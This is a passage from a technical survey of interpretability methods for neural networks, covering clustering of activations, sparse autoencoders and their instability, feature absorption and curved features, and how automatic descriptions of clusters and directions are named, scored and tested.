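A mixture of factor analysers still assumes that each region is a stretched blob, densest at its centroid. If one region covered a whole ring, the model would assign the highest density to the empty middle. Several small regions spaced around the ring would fit much better, and a mixture with enough regions can learn this arrangement. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% had at least one region with the same theme among their three nearest neighbours, which suggests that many concepts extend over several regions. Activations unlike anything in the training data remain a problem because the method must assign them to a region even if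 none fits, but their large reconstruction error makes them recognisable.

### What to report beside a centroid

A few extra measurements can reveal most of these problems, so a full mixture is not always necessary. The spread is the easiest to compute. For activations of length 1, the length of the centroid gives the average similarity between members, unless the cluster is tiny. The main axes of variation within the cluster then show whether the members differ in every direction or mostly along a few. If two axes are strong, the members are worth plotting, because the plot will show any ring or separate groups.

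Examples from a cluster should include members far from the centroid as well as near it. The distant ones would show where the cluster's description stops applying, but the study of Qwen2.5-7B did not give its judge any. A random sample is also useful, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most members may be at a similar distance from the centroid, and both the nearest and the farthest can be unusual.

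To find subgroups, a researcher can cluster the members again, or sort them by available labels such as language or source, and report the size of each group. Sizes of 990 and 10, for example, would reveal a rare group that can't be seen in the average. Very small groups may be due to chance, so it helps to check whether they reappear in new data.

The last measurement is stability. For k-means, a researcher runs the algorithm again from different starting points and on different samples, then matches each centroid to its closest counterpart. For Exemplar Partitioning, the researcher changes the order of the data, as Rumbelow did. Clusters with similar averages can have different members, so the researcher should also check how many of the same activations are grouped together each time.

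## Sparse dictionaries: finding directions instead of regions

Clustering describes an activation by the region it falls in. Capturing detail that the centroid omits requires either finer regions or, as in the mixture of factor analysers, extra directions specific to each region. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead describes every activation as a sum of a few directions from one large shared dictionary. SAEs are the most widely used method for discovering features in language models without labels.

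### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that a researcher trains on activations recorded from one layer of the network under study. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, set out its parts. The encoder computes one number for each direction in the dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The encoder multiplies the activation *h* by each row of the matrix W_enc and adds a constant, as a linear probe does. It therefore resembles thousands of probes side by side, except that they are trained without labels specifying what each should detect.

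The function σ is the sparsity rule, which sets most of the numbers to zero. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. JumpReLU also zeroes positive numbers below a threshold. TopK keeps the *K* largest numbers and zeroes the rest. The remaining nonzero numbers are the strengths of the active directions.

The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to reduce the loss:

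L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total strength, which pushes an SAE with the ReLU rule to use few directions. TopK doesn't need the penalty because it limits the number of directions directly. The columns of W_dec usually have a fixed length of 1, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller.

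The dictionary normally has many more directions than the activation has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 directions on a layer of Gemma-2-2B whose activations have 2,304 numbers. Between 80 and 320 directions were active at a time.

In Levine's pentagon, five features lie in a plane. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the five directions gives 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62 and −0.5. An encoder that adds −0.31 to each projection and applies ReLU gets 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the decoder rebuilds the activation exactly. When feature 1 is present alone, the projections are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding −0.31 correctly brings features 2 and 5 to 0, but it also reduces feature 1 to 0.69. No encoder of this form, whatever its weights, can give feature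 1 a strength of exactly 1 when it is alone, when it occurs with feature 2 and when it occurs with feature 5, and still give 0 when it is absent.

### K-means as a special case

K-means does the same job as an SAE that may use only one entry of its dictionary at a time. The squared distance from an activation to a centroid μ is

‖h − μ‖² = ‖h‖² − 2(μ·h − ½‖μ‖²)

The term ‖h‖² in the squared distance ‖h − μ‖² is the same for every centroid μ, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest μ·h − ½‖μ‖². An encoder can compute this with the centroids as its rows and −½‖μ‖² as its constants, and TopK with *K* = 1 then picks the nearest centroid. If the chosen entry always has strength 1 and the decoder's columns are the centroids, the output is the nearest centroid and the reconstruction error is the k-means error J.

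An SAE relaxes this by allowing several active entries and letting their strengths vary. It still divides the space into regions, one for each set of directions that can be active together. Budd and colleagues show that a TopK SAE with *d* directions can have as many regions as there are ways to choose *K* of them, which is 816 for *d* = 18 and *K* = 3.

They also prove that an SAE is not the most accurate method of this general kind. Giving each region its own average and main axes of variation, much as in a mixture of factor analysers, can produce a lower error, but the third axis in one region is then unrelated to the third axis in another. Using an SAE means accepting some extra error so that a direction can keep the same meaning wherever it is active.

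### Eighteen directions or 150 regions

Sharing directions reduces the number of dictionary entries most when attributes combine freely. Suppose each text in a collection is in one of ten languages, for one of three audiences and about one of five topics, and these attributes are independent. If the network adds one direction for each attribute value, a dictionary needs 10 + 3 + 5 = 18 directions, while a clustering that distinguishes every combination needs 10 × 3 × 5 = 150 regions. A fourth attribute with four values would raise the totals to 22 directions and 600 regions.

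Directions also make better use of the data. With 15,000 texts spread evenly, each of the 150 regions would contain 100 examples, but the direction for each language could be learned from 1,500. If the collection included no Finnish texts about law for children, there would be no region for them, but the directions for Finnish, law and children could still describe such a text.

The disadvantage is that each text now needs three active entries instead of one, and SAE training discourages active entries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six directions, such as "blue" and "square", while a larger one might learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", because it can then describe each object with one active entry instead of two.

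The same could happen with the texts. If the three directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty is 3λ. A single direction pointing towards their sum gives an equally good reconstruction with a strength of √3, so its penalty is only about 1.73λ. An SAE with at least 150 spare entries could therefore reduce its loss by learning the 150 combinations, and it would then behave like a clustering.

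### What good reconstruction shows

Researchers often judge an SAE by its explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that its reconstructions account for. One researcher tested whether a high value shows that the activations really are sums of a few features. The weekend experiment used k-means, with as many clusters as an SAE had directions, on the 512-number activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

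K-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance in two layers. Basic SAEs explained about as much, although better ones often exceeded 90%. Readers helped correct an initial k-means result of up to 90%, which had used a different definition of explained variance. One reader tested GPT-2 and found that 3,072 clusters explained about 87% of the variance, compared with about 95% for an SAE with 32 active directions.

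K-means did this by assigning each activation to a single cluster, without summing any features. An SAE's good reconstruction therefore cannot by itself show that activations are sums of features. The k-means result must still come from some structure in the activations, which could be tight clusters or just a few directions with very large variation. If the activations varied randomly and equally in all 512 dimensions, with a normal distribution, no set of 16,384 centroids could explain more than about 4% of the variance.

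Korznikov and colleagues tested the inference on artificial data with known features. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each example. When some features were much more common than others, as is likely in real text, four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions belonged to the most common features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions and the others almost none, so the choice of sparsity rule can greatly affect how many true directions an SAE recovers, even when the explained variance is similar.

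Researchers compared ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73 and ordinary SAEs scored 0.72. The most successful version still let its directions turn by up to 37 degrees during training. Even so, the standard scores barely distinguished freely trained directions from those kept near their random starting values.

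### Different seeds, different directions

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the directions it learns were properties of the network, SAEs with different seeds should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the directions of two SAEs to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a direction as shared if comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. This threshold is fairly generous, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

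Two SAEs with 32,768 directions each, trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their directions. On Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 directions, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's directions had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with longer training. ReLU SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs, the opposite of what one might expect from TopK's success on artificial data.

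Some of the unmatched directions were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could recognise its examples with a score of 0.865 out of 1. It had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to its partner in the other SAE. A single SAE evidently misses many features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides up the activations in a useful way rather than listing the features the model uses. Clusters also change between runs, as Rumbelow's reordered dictionaries showed, so this instability is not a reason to prefer regions.

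In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to find out which directions are unstable. A direction reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average, but most reappeared in either nearly all of them or hardly any. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to detect word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable ones did much more.

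The unstable directions also tended to lie in the same part of activation space in every SAE. If two features vary within a plane, two SAEs may both find the plane but describe it with different pairs of axes, one rotated from the other. This could plausibly explain some of the instability. But the shared part had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable directions, so it only loosely constrains where an unstable direction can point.

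### Autoencoders on random networks

Elman's clustering study lacked a comparison with an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the corresponding control for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights in each matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the models as they were before training. Then they trained SAEs on all of these and had a language model describe a sample of 100 directions from each SAE.

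Each description was scored by how well a language model could use it to tell whether the highlighted tokens in a passage activated the direction. In many settings, the AUROC was similar for trained and random models, especially the larger ones. It fell almost to chance in a further control that replaced every occurrence of a word with a new random vector. So the descriptions captured something real, but much of it may have been in the text before the network processed it. A random network still gives the same word similar activations in different places, and an SAE can learn a direction for that word.

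The directions did differ in a way that the scores did not reflect. In trained models, directions in deeper layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. In random models, they still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. An SAE direction with a clear description is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the feature, particularly if the description is a single word. A direction that responds to many different words with a common theme is stronger evidence, provided the same analysis of a random network does not also produce it.

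### Splitting and absorption

The directions in a dictionary also depend on its size. A direction in a small SAE may split into several more specific ones in a larger SAE. In an early example, a direction for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate directions for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting is harmless if the researcher can still recognise all the parts, but *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identifies a less obvious problem.

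An SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B had a direction that seemed to detect words beginning with S. It was active on most such words but inactive on "short", which had its own direction. The "short" direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S". This was about a fifth of the main direction's similarity, but the "short" direction was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Removing the "short" direction sharply reduced the model's preference for S when it was asked for the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of the direction that did not point along the probe had no significant effect.

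Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. The "short" feature always occurs with the "starts with S" feature. If the two features have directions at right angles and each has strength 1, using both directions adds a penalty of 2λ, while using a single direction for their sum adds 1.41λ. In a toy experiment with four features, an SAE recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE learned a direction for their sum and stopped using the more general feature's direction whenever both were present.

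Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. A researcher who read only the examples that activate the "starts with S" direction would not notice the S words that fail to activate it. This makes an SAE direction risky as a detector for something like deception. None of the SAEs matched a supervised probe at identifying first letters.

Leask and colleagues also found that many directions are combinations. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke down the direction for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "prominent figures". Small dictionaries left some information out altogether. Adding certain directions from a larger SAE to a smaller one reduced its reconstruction error, which would not happen if the larger SAE had only divided the same features more finely. On this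 evidence, neither a small nor a large dictionary is both complete and free of combinations.

### Curved features

Some features, such as the day of the week, lie on a circle, so an SAE cannot capture them with a single direction. Two axes are enough to locate a point on the circle, but the strengths in an ordinary SAE cannot be negative, so it may need extra directions for the opposite sides. It could also learn one direction for each day. Both solutions can reconstruct the activations perfectly, but only the first treats the circle as a unit.

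Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this problem for manifolds, which here means curved shapes with few dimensions. An SAE captures a manifold if the same small group of directions describes every point on it. It tiles the manifold if different directions cover different parts, such as one direction for each day of the week. They found that SAEs trained on real activations mostly did a mixture of the two, which they call dilution. In dilution, many directions overlap, and some cover a small part of the manifold while others cover a large part. In experiments on artificial manifolds, too few active directions broke the shapes into pieces and too many caused dilution.

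Seeds also disagree because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. When several directions tile a curve together, one of them may look meaningless on its own because its meaning depends on the others in its group. But if the model has seven separate states for the days, as Gupta and colleagues found, then using one direction for each is reasonable. Tiling is a more serious problem for features that vary continuously, such as temperature or colour.

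Block-sparse methods use a group of directions as the basic unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) divides the dictionary into these groups, called blocks. The simplest of its three versions of the method keeps the blocks with the largest overall strength and sets the others to zero. Within an active block, all the strengths can vary and be negative, so a block of two directions can describe a whole circle.

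The methods were tested on artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes. The block that best matched a shape accounted for 93% to 97% of the variance in that shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for the best match in a TopK SAE. This comparison favours blocks, because the data fit their assumptions and a single SAE direction could never describe a whole circle. The published version of the mixture of factor analysers also failed the test, because it assigns each activation to one region, whereas each of these activations was a sum of several shapes. In DINOv3, a vision network, blocks typically found features with two to four dimensions.

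### The theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), Peng, Kleinberg and Garg offer a more optimistic account of why dictionaries vary. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* features from a fixed list of atoms, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for the activation to determine which atoms are present. They prove that, if the atoms' strengths vary freely in every combination, every dictionary that describes the activations exactly sometimes needs at least *K* directions. If such a dictionary has fewer entries than there are atoms, it sometimes needs at least 2*K*.

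In the earlier example, one direction could represent a language, an audience and a topic together because each always had strength 1. If the language could be strong while the topic was weak, no single direction would fit all texts with that combination, and the 150 combined directions could no longer adequately replace the 18 separate ones.

Real dictionaries are probably too small to include every atom, so the theory's main result concerns small ones. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs that contain atom *i*, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms rarer than the *m*-th most common. A well-trained dictionary of size *m* recovers atom *i* if

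pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where *C* is a constant. In other words, the dictionary recovers atoms that are common compared with everything it has no room for. As it grows, T(m) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. Two dictionaries can therefore differ in their rare directions and still agree about the common ones, which fits the pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues found across seeds.

Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 directions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 had a match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the shared proportion was usually about 1% and never more than 15%. As the dictionaries grew, the SAEs kept a similar number of broad features and added narrow ones,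 while k-means clusters only became smaller as their number increased.

They also predicted that a general feature lost through splitting should return in a large enough dictionary. With 512 directions, one direction was active on at least 88% of the examples for each of the prefixes "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". With 2,048, the most general "a" direction was active on only 24% of the "ab" examples and 39% of the "as" examples, and more specific directions had largely replaced the general one. With 131,072, a general direction was again active on at least 93% of the examples for each of the four prefixes, and each prefix also had its own direction.

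The temporary loss disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active directions as the largest. Peng and colleagues therefore suspect that much splitting comes from forcing SAEs to use too few directions at once. This is hard to reconcile with Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption persisted across many sizes and levels of sparsity, though they studied single-token activations and dictionaries of at most about 65,000 directions. Repeating the new tests on token activations would help settle this. Running them on a randomly initialised network would show how much of the agreement comes from the text, because common words could produce stable directions even without training.

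### Better coding for each activation

Another reply is that the instability comes partly from the encoder, which has to find the strengths in a single step. In the pentagon, no single-step encoder could be right in every case, but a procedure that searched for the best strengths for each activation separately could be. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a method, ConSDL, which holds the dictionary fixed while it searches for a few strengths that rebuild the activation well. It then recalculates those strengths without the penalty, which would make them too small, and updates the dictionary. A further penalty stops directions that are active together from becoming too similar.

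On artificial data, ConSDL recovered the true directions and strengths almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with large dictionaries and many rare features, where SAEs did badly. This required searching for strengths throughout training. When Choi and colleagues took a finished ReLU SAE with about 3,000 directions and searched for better strengths afterwards, the correlation with the true strengths rose from 0.83 to 0.98. For an SAE with about 12,000 directions, which had mostly learned the wrong dictionary, it rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

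On real language and vision models, agreement between seeds was 17.6% higher for directions and 35.9% higher for strengths than the average of six kinds of SAE. On the artificial data, methods whose results agreed more between seeds also tended to recover more of the ground truth. But agreement alone doesn't show that a method has found the network's features. Principal component analysis gives the same axes every time on the same data, and few researchers would take those axes to be features.

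### Neurons as units

In late 2026, Goodfire, the interpretability company behind both papers on curved features, argued that researchers may not need a learned dictionary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents this as a working hypothesis. On this view, the apparently unrelated concepts that activate a neuron are mostly extensions of one another. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) had one main role, though Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one role. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model raised its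 prediction loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be strongly active in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Their results apply to neurons inside the MLPs and do not provide meaningful axes for the residual stream, where many SAEs operate.

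## Giving names to clusters and directions after they are found

Clusters, SAE directions and neurons come without names. A discovery method might return region 412 or direction 30,077, and someone still has to work out what it represents. People supply the description, so human concepts enter at the end of the process instead of the beginning. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) presents tools for finding important directions without preset concepts. One tool displays images that lie along a direction, but the user has to decide what they have in common.

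Even a fully automatic naming method needs a vocabulary to choose from. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space, and named each direction after the closest of 20,000 common English words. Some names worked well, such as "asleep" for a direction that was most active on pictures of sleeping animals of different species. But the method names every direction, even if no word in the list is close to it. In a user study, participants found the images for a direction less consistent the further the direction was from its name. Rao and colleagues expected a larger vocabulary to help.

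### From examples to a tested description

In the usual procedure, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a direction most strongly, or those nearest a cluster's centroid, and describes what they share. A judge then sees only the description and some new passages, and predicts which of those passages activate the direction or belong to the cluster. The passages must be new because a description written to fit certain examples will fit those examples.

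*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a careful procedure for describing SAE directions in GPT-2, with about 500,000 tokens of text for writing the descriptions and another 500,000 for testing them. For each direction, a language model wrote a description after reading up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the range of activation strengths, which included weak examples. A different language model then used the description to distinguish up to 50 passages that activated the direction from 50 random ones that did not. In a harder version of the test, the inactive passages were ones that activated a similar direction.

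### Precision and recall

A description can fail by covering too much or too little. If "members" are the passages in a cluster, or those that activate a direction, then

precision = members that fit the description / all passages that fit it

recall = members that fit the description / all members

Suppose a collection of 100,000 passages includes a cluster of 1,000, all about sport. Only 250 of these are about football, but they happen to include the 20 nearest the centroid. Outside the cluster there are 250 more passages about sport, of which 50 are about football. A researcher who reads the top 20 might choose any of three labels:

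| Label | Top 20 that fit | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 20 | 83% | 25% | 0.38 | 99.2% |
| Sport | 20 | 80% | 100% | 0.89 | 99.8% |
| Leisure | 20 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 96.0% |

The row for "leisure" is calculated on the assumption that the label fits all 1,000 members and 4,000 other passages. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if precision and recall are both high.

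The top 20 passages fit the label "football" as well as "sport", although only a quarter of the cluster is about football. Twenty passages chosen at random would include only about five on football, which would rule out that label. For this reason, *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) samples examples evenly from ten levels of activation strength.

Accuracy is misleading here because so few passages belong to the cluster that a label that matched no passages would still be 99% accurate. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) makes this point about SAE directions, which are inactive on most text, and uses F1 instead.

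Using equal numbers of members and non-members avoids that problem but makes broad labels look better than they are. "Leisure" fits only about 4% of the passages outside the cluster. In a test with 50 members and 50 random non-members, it would fit all the members and about two non-members, so its precision would be 96% instead of 20%. Non-members that resemble the members are a much better test of a broad label.

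### Different meanings on different datasets

A description can also depend on where the examples came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports an early demonstration using four collections of text. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 seemed to be about song titles in one collection, described events with dates in another, and showed yet another pattern elsewhere.

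The neuron represented something far more complex than the one simple concept anyone would have seen in it from a single collection. The same illusion arose with linear combinations of activations, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not avoid it.

The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. Similar sentences lie close together, so the most extreme examples along almost any direction may share a theme. If song titles have a projection of 5 onto some direction and dated events have a projection of 4, the direction will seem to detect song titles in a collection that contains both, but dated events in a collection without song titles. Testing a description on several collections can expose the illusion. The decoy test on Qwen2.5-7B would have missed it because all the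 test's passages came from the same collection.

### Recent tests of automatic descriptions

As absorption shows, a direction may be inactive on many texts that fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without written descriptions, so that poor wording could not affect the result. They gave a language model 15 examples that activated a direction, asked it for ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the direction. They examined 1,347 directions that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, from an SAE with about a million directions on Gemma-2-2B. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

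Raters who didn't know which texts were real judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a direction to be indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged other real examples the same way 83% of the time, so the new texts were good imitations. Only 6% of the high-scoring directions stayed inactive on half or more of the new texts. But Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly 80% of the directions they sampled, because these were either too rare or no longer active when the surrounding text was shortened. The remaining directions may have been unusually simple.

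Abstract labels are especially risky because simple cues often accompany abstract properties. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined directions that seemed to represent reasoning. They inserted tokens into text to see whether particular words could activate the directions, and used a language model to search for counterexamples. The ICML summary, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that SAEs can favour simple properties that occur alongside reasoning.

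The scores can be hard to interpret. In a test called fuzzing, a judge sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether they match the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored results for 500 GPT-2 directions on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. The software had used different rules to mark active and inactive passages, so the active ones had 1.9 marks on average and the inactive ones had 3.6. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in each inactive passage, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage, while the language models that read the descriptions were right 83.8% of the time. On another 500 directions, a rule that was not given the number in advance was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

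The language models apparently did not use this shortcut, since removing it did not change the score of the one Chen tested. Their scores may therefore reflect the descriptions, but a score that a counting rule can beat is weak evidence of that. Swapping the descriptions between directions is a more direct check. On ordinary text without marks, a judge's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 on average when it had the right description, and at 0.013 when it had the wrong one. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained information about the 49 directions tested, though they left much of the variation unexplained. Chen found that the level of a score can mean little by itself, but did not find that earlier rankings of SAEs were wrong.

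*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to write a description from the direction itself, to try to avoid the weaknesses of working from examples. The method still relies on existing descriptions, which a language model checks against marked passages. The instructions for this check warn against vague labels such as "things" and "important words".

### Predicting clusters from known attributes

Another way to interpret clusters is to start with a list of attributes and see how well they predict which cluster an input belongs to. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, did this for image networks trained without labels. They used k-means to divide each network's activations into 1,000 clusters. Ready-made classifiers tagged the images with objects, scenes, materials and textures, and a linear model learned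 to predict an image's cluster from its tags. The score is the mutual information between clusters and attributes:

I = H(cluster) − H(cluster | attributes)

H(cluster) is the uncertainty about an image's cluster before its attributes are known, and H(cluster | attributes) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The linear model may overestimate the remaining uncertainty, so the method tends to underestimate the mutual information. The estimate also rises with the number of clusters, so comparisons between networks must use the same number.

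Unlike an ordinary probe, a reverse probe can identify a cluster that corresponds to a combination of attributes. Suppose a network puts red squares at (−1, 1), blue squares at (1, 1), blue circles at (−1, −1) and red circles at (1, −1). As with the striped and plain animals in the section on probing, a linear probe can detect shape but does no better than chance on "red". The reverse probe gives the red-square cluster one weight for "red" and another for "square", so that cluster scores highest when both are present. If the four clusters are equally common, knowing the colour and shape reduces the uncertainty about which cluster an input belongs to from two bits to zero.

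Laina and colleagues say that such a network has discovered "red square" without identifying "red" in isolation. A network may also fail to identify either attribute in isolation. If the clusters lay in a row in the order red square, blue circle, blue square, red circle, no single cut would separate the colours or the shapes, but the two attributes together would identify the cluster. A nonlinear probe could read each attribute separately in both arrangements, so "not encoded alone" here means only that no single direction is enough.

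The method can explain a cluster only with attributes that somebody has listed. Two clusters in one network matched the label "French horn", and the probe could distinguish them much better after Laina and colleagues added concepts such as "person". When they used all their attributes, the highest score for a standard-sized ResNet-50 trained without labels was about 71.5 out of 100. The rest could be noise or features that none of the attributes described, and the score can't be used to determine which.

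### Nearby inputs with different attributes

Some clusters may have no good description in terms of the attributes people care about. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in methods that group the images a classifier gets wrong and then describe each group. They measured distances between CLIP's activations for celebrity photographs from a dataset that covers 40 attributes. Two photographs that shared at least five attributes were farther apart than two random ones 34% of the time, and two that shared at least seven were farther apart 25% of the time. If shared attributes made no difference, both figures would be 50%.

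Rezaei and colleagues therefore started with the names, using a model to tag every image and then searching for combinations of tags on which the classifier did badly. Its accuracy on apes was 86% overall but 42% on images tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". On new images, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, about 55% with any two, and about 70% with any one. The groups have clear descriptions because they are defined by tags, but the search cannot find problems the tags do not cover. Tags can also be ambiguous, since "white" might refer to the animal or to something in the background.

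The distances show that a researcher cannot assume that nearby inputs share the attributes on a particular list. They are not evidence that CLIP groups images badly, because there may be good reasons to separate photographs that share a few attributes, especially if they differ in many others.

### Why labels favour the dominant property

When members of a cluster share several properties, its label tends to describe only the strongest. Rumbelow illustrates this with activations for colour words that depend strongly on the colour, less on the language and least on the word's grammatical role. For example, suppose there are ten colours, two languages and three roles, each with its own direction at right angles to the others, and that the strengths are 5 for colour, 2 for language and 1 for role. Two activations that differ only in colour have a squared distance of 5² + 5² = 50, compared with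 8 if they differ only in language and 2 if they differ only in role.

If the method groups activations whose squared distance is below 20, it produces ten regions, one for each colour. A threshold of 5 produces 20, one for each colour in each language, and a threshold of 1 produces 60. As in Rumbelow's experiment with pairs of colours, no threshold produces a region for a weaker property alone, such as all French words or all nouns. At the finest level, red has six regions, and a person or language model would probably label all of them "red", because that is the most obvious property their members share. A property that is always weaker than another can therefore affect how the regions are divided without appearing in any of their names.

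Rumbelow suggests describing how a region differs from its neighbours. Subtracting the average for red English nouns from the average for red French nouns gives

(5 red + 2 French + 1 noun) − (5 red + 2 English + 1 noun) = 2 French − 2 English

Subtracting the vector for red nouns in another language from the vector for red French nouns cancels the colour and the grammatical role, leaving the language. The choice of neighbour matters because the regions closest to red French nouns contain other red French words, and a comparison with those would reveal the grammatical role instead. To name the difference, a researcher could look at which words the remaining vector favours, or ask a language model how the passages in the two regions differ. Rumbelow leaves both ideas for future work.

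Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, say that descriptions of SAE directions tend to be too broad. They test descriptions with a related comparison, using sentences that are similar to the active ones but do not activate the direction, and find that these are better at exposing wrong descriptions. Descriptions of the differences between regions need a similar test, because a language model asked for a difference will usually suggest one, even if the boundary depends only on the order in which the activations arrived. If the difference is real, a judge who knows only its description should be able to sort new passages into the correct regions.

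## Testing whether a feature drives the model's predictions

A description can fit every member of a cluster even if the network doesn't use the property it describes. To show that the network uses it, a researcher has to connect the property to the output, and three findings can look like such a connection. The network may give most members of a cluster the same prediction. The output may be sensitive to a direction, so that a tiny step along it would raise or lower a score. Or changing the feature inside the network may change the output. These findings can disagree, and only the last directly tests whether the network uses the property.

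### A cluster that goes with a prediction

Suppose an image classifier recognises cows by the shape of the animal alone, but one of its layers also represents grass. A researcher clusters that layer's activations for 2,000 photographs and finds a cluster of 1,000 with grassy backgrounds. The table gives the number of photographs that the classifier calls "cow":

| Photographs | In the grass cluster | Outside it |
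|---|---|---|
| Cows | 950 of 950 | 50 of 50 |
| Other animals | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 |
| All | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 50 of 1,000 (5%) |

The rows above the bottom one show that the cluster makes no difference to the prediction once the animal is known, although grass looks decisive in the bottom row. If the researcher removed only the grass from the activations of the 950 cows in the cluster, the classifier would still call them all cows.

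Splitting the counts like this requires the researcher to have thought of the animal's shape as a rival explanation and to have labels for it, but intervening on the grass does not. Association is especially weak evidence near the end of a network. The network computes its output directly from the last activations, so inputs with similar activations there must get similar scores, and almost any clustering will line up with the predictions.

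The direction that raises a class's score can also differ from the direction in which the class's activations lie. In a classifier with a linear final layer, each class has a weight vector, and the class's score rises fastest along that vector. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) compared these vectors with the final activations of ResNet34, an image classifier, on three datasets. The average cosine similarity between a class's weight vector and its activations was 0.46 to 0.51, an angle of about 60 degrees. The average similarity between the class's centroid and those activations was 0.79 to 0.93.

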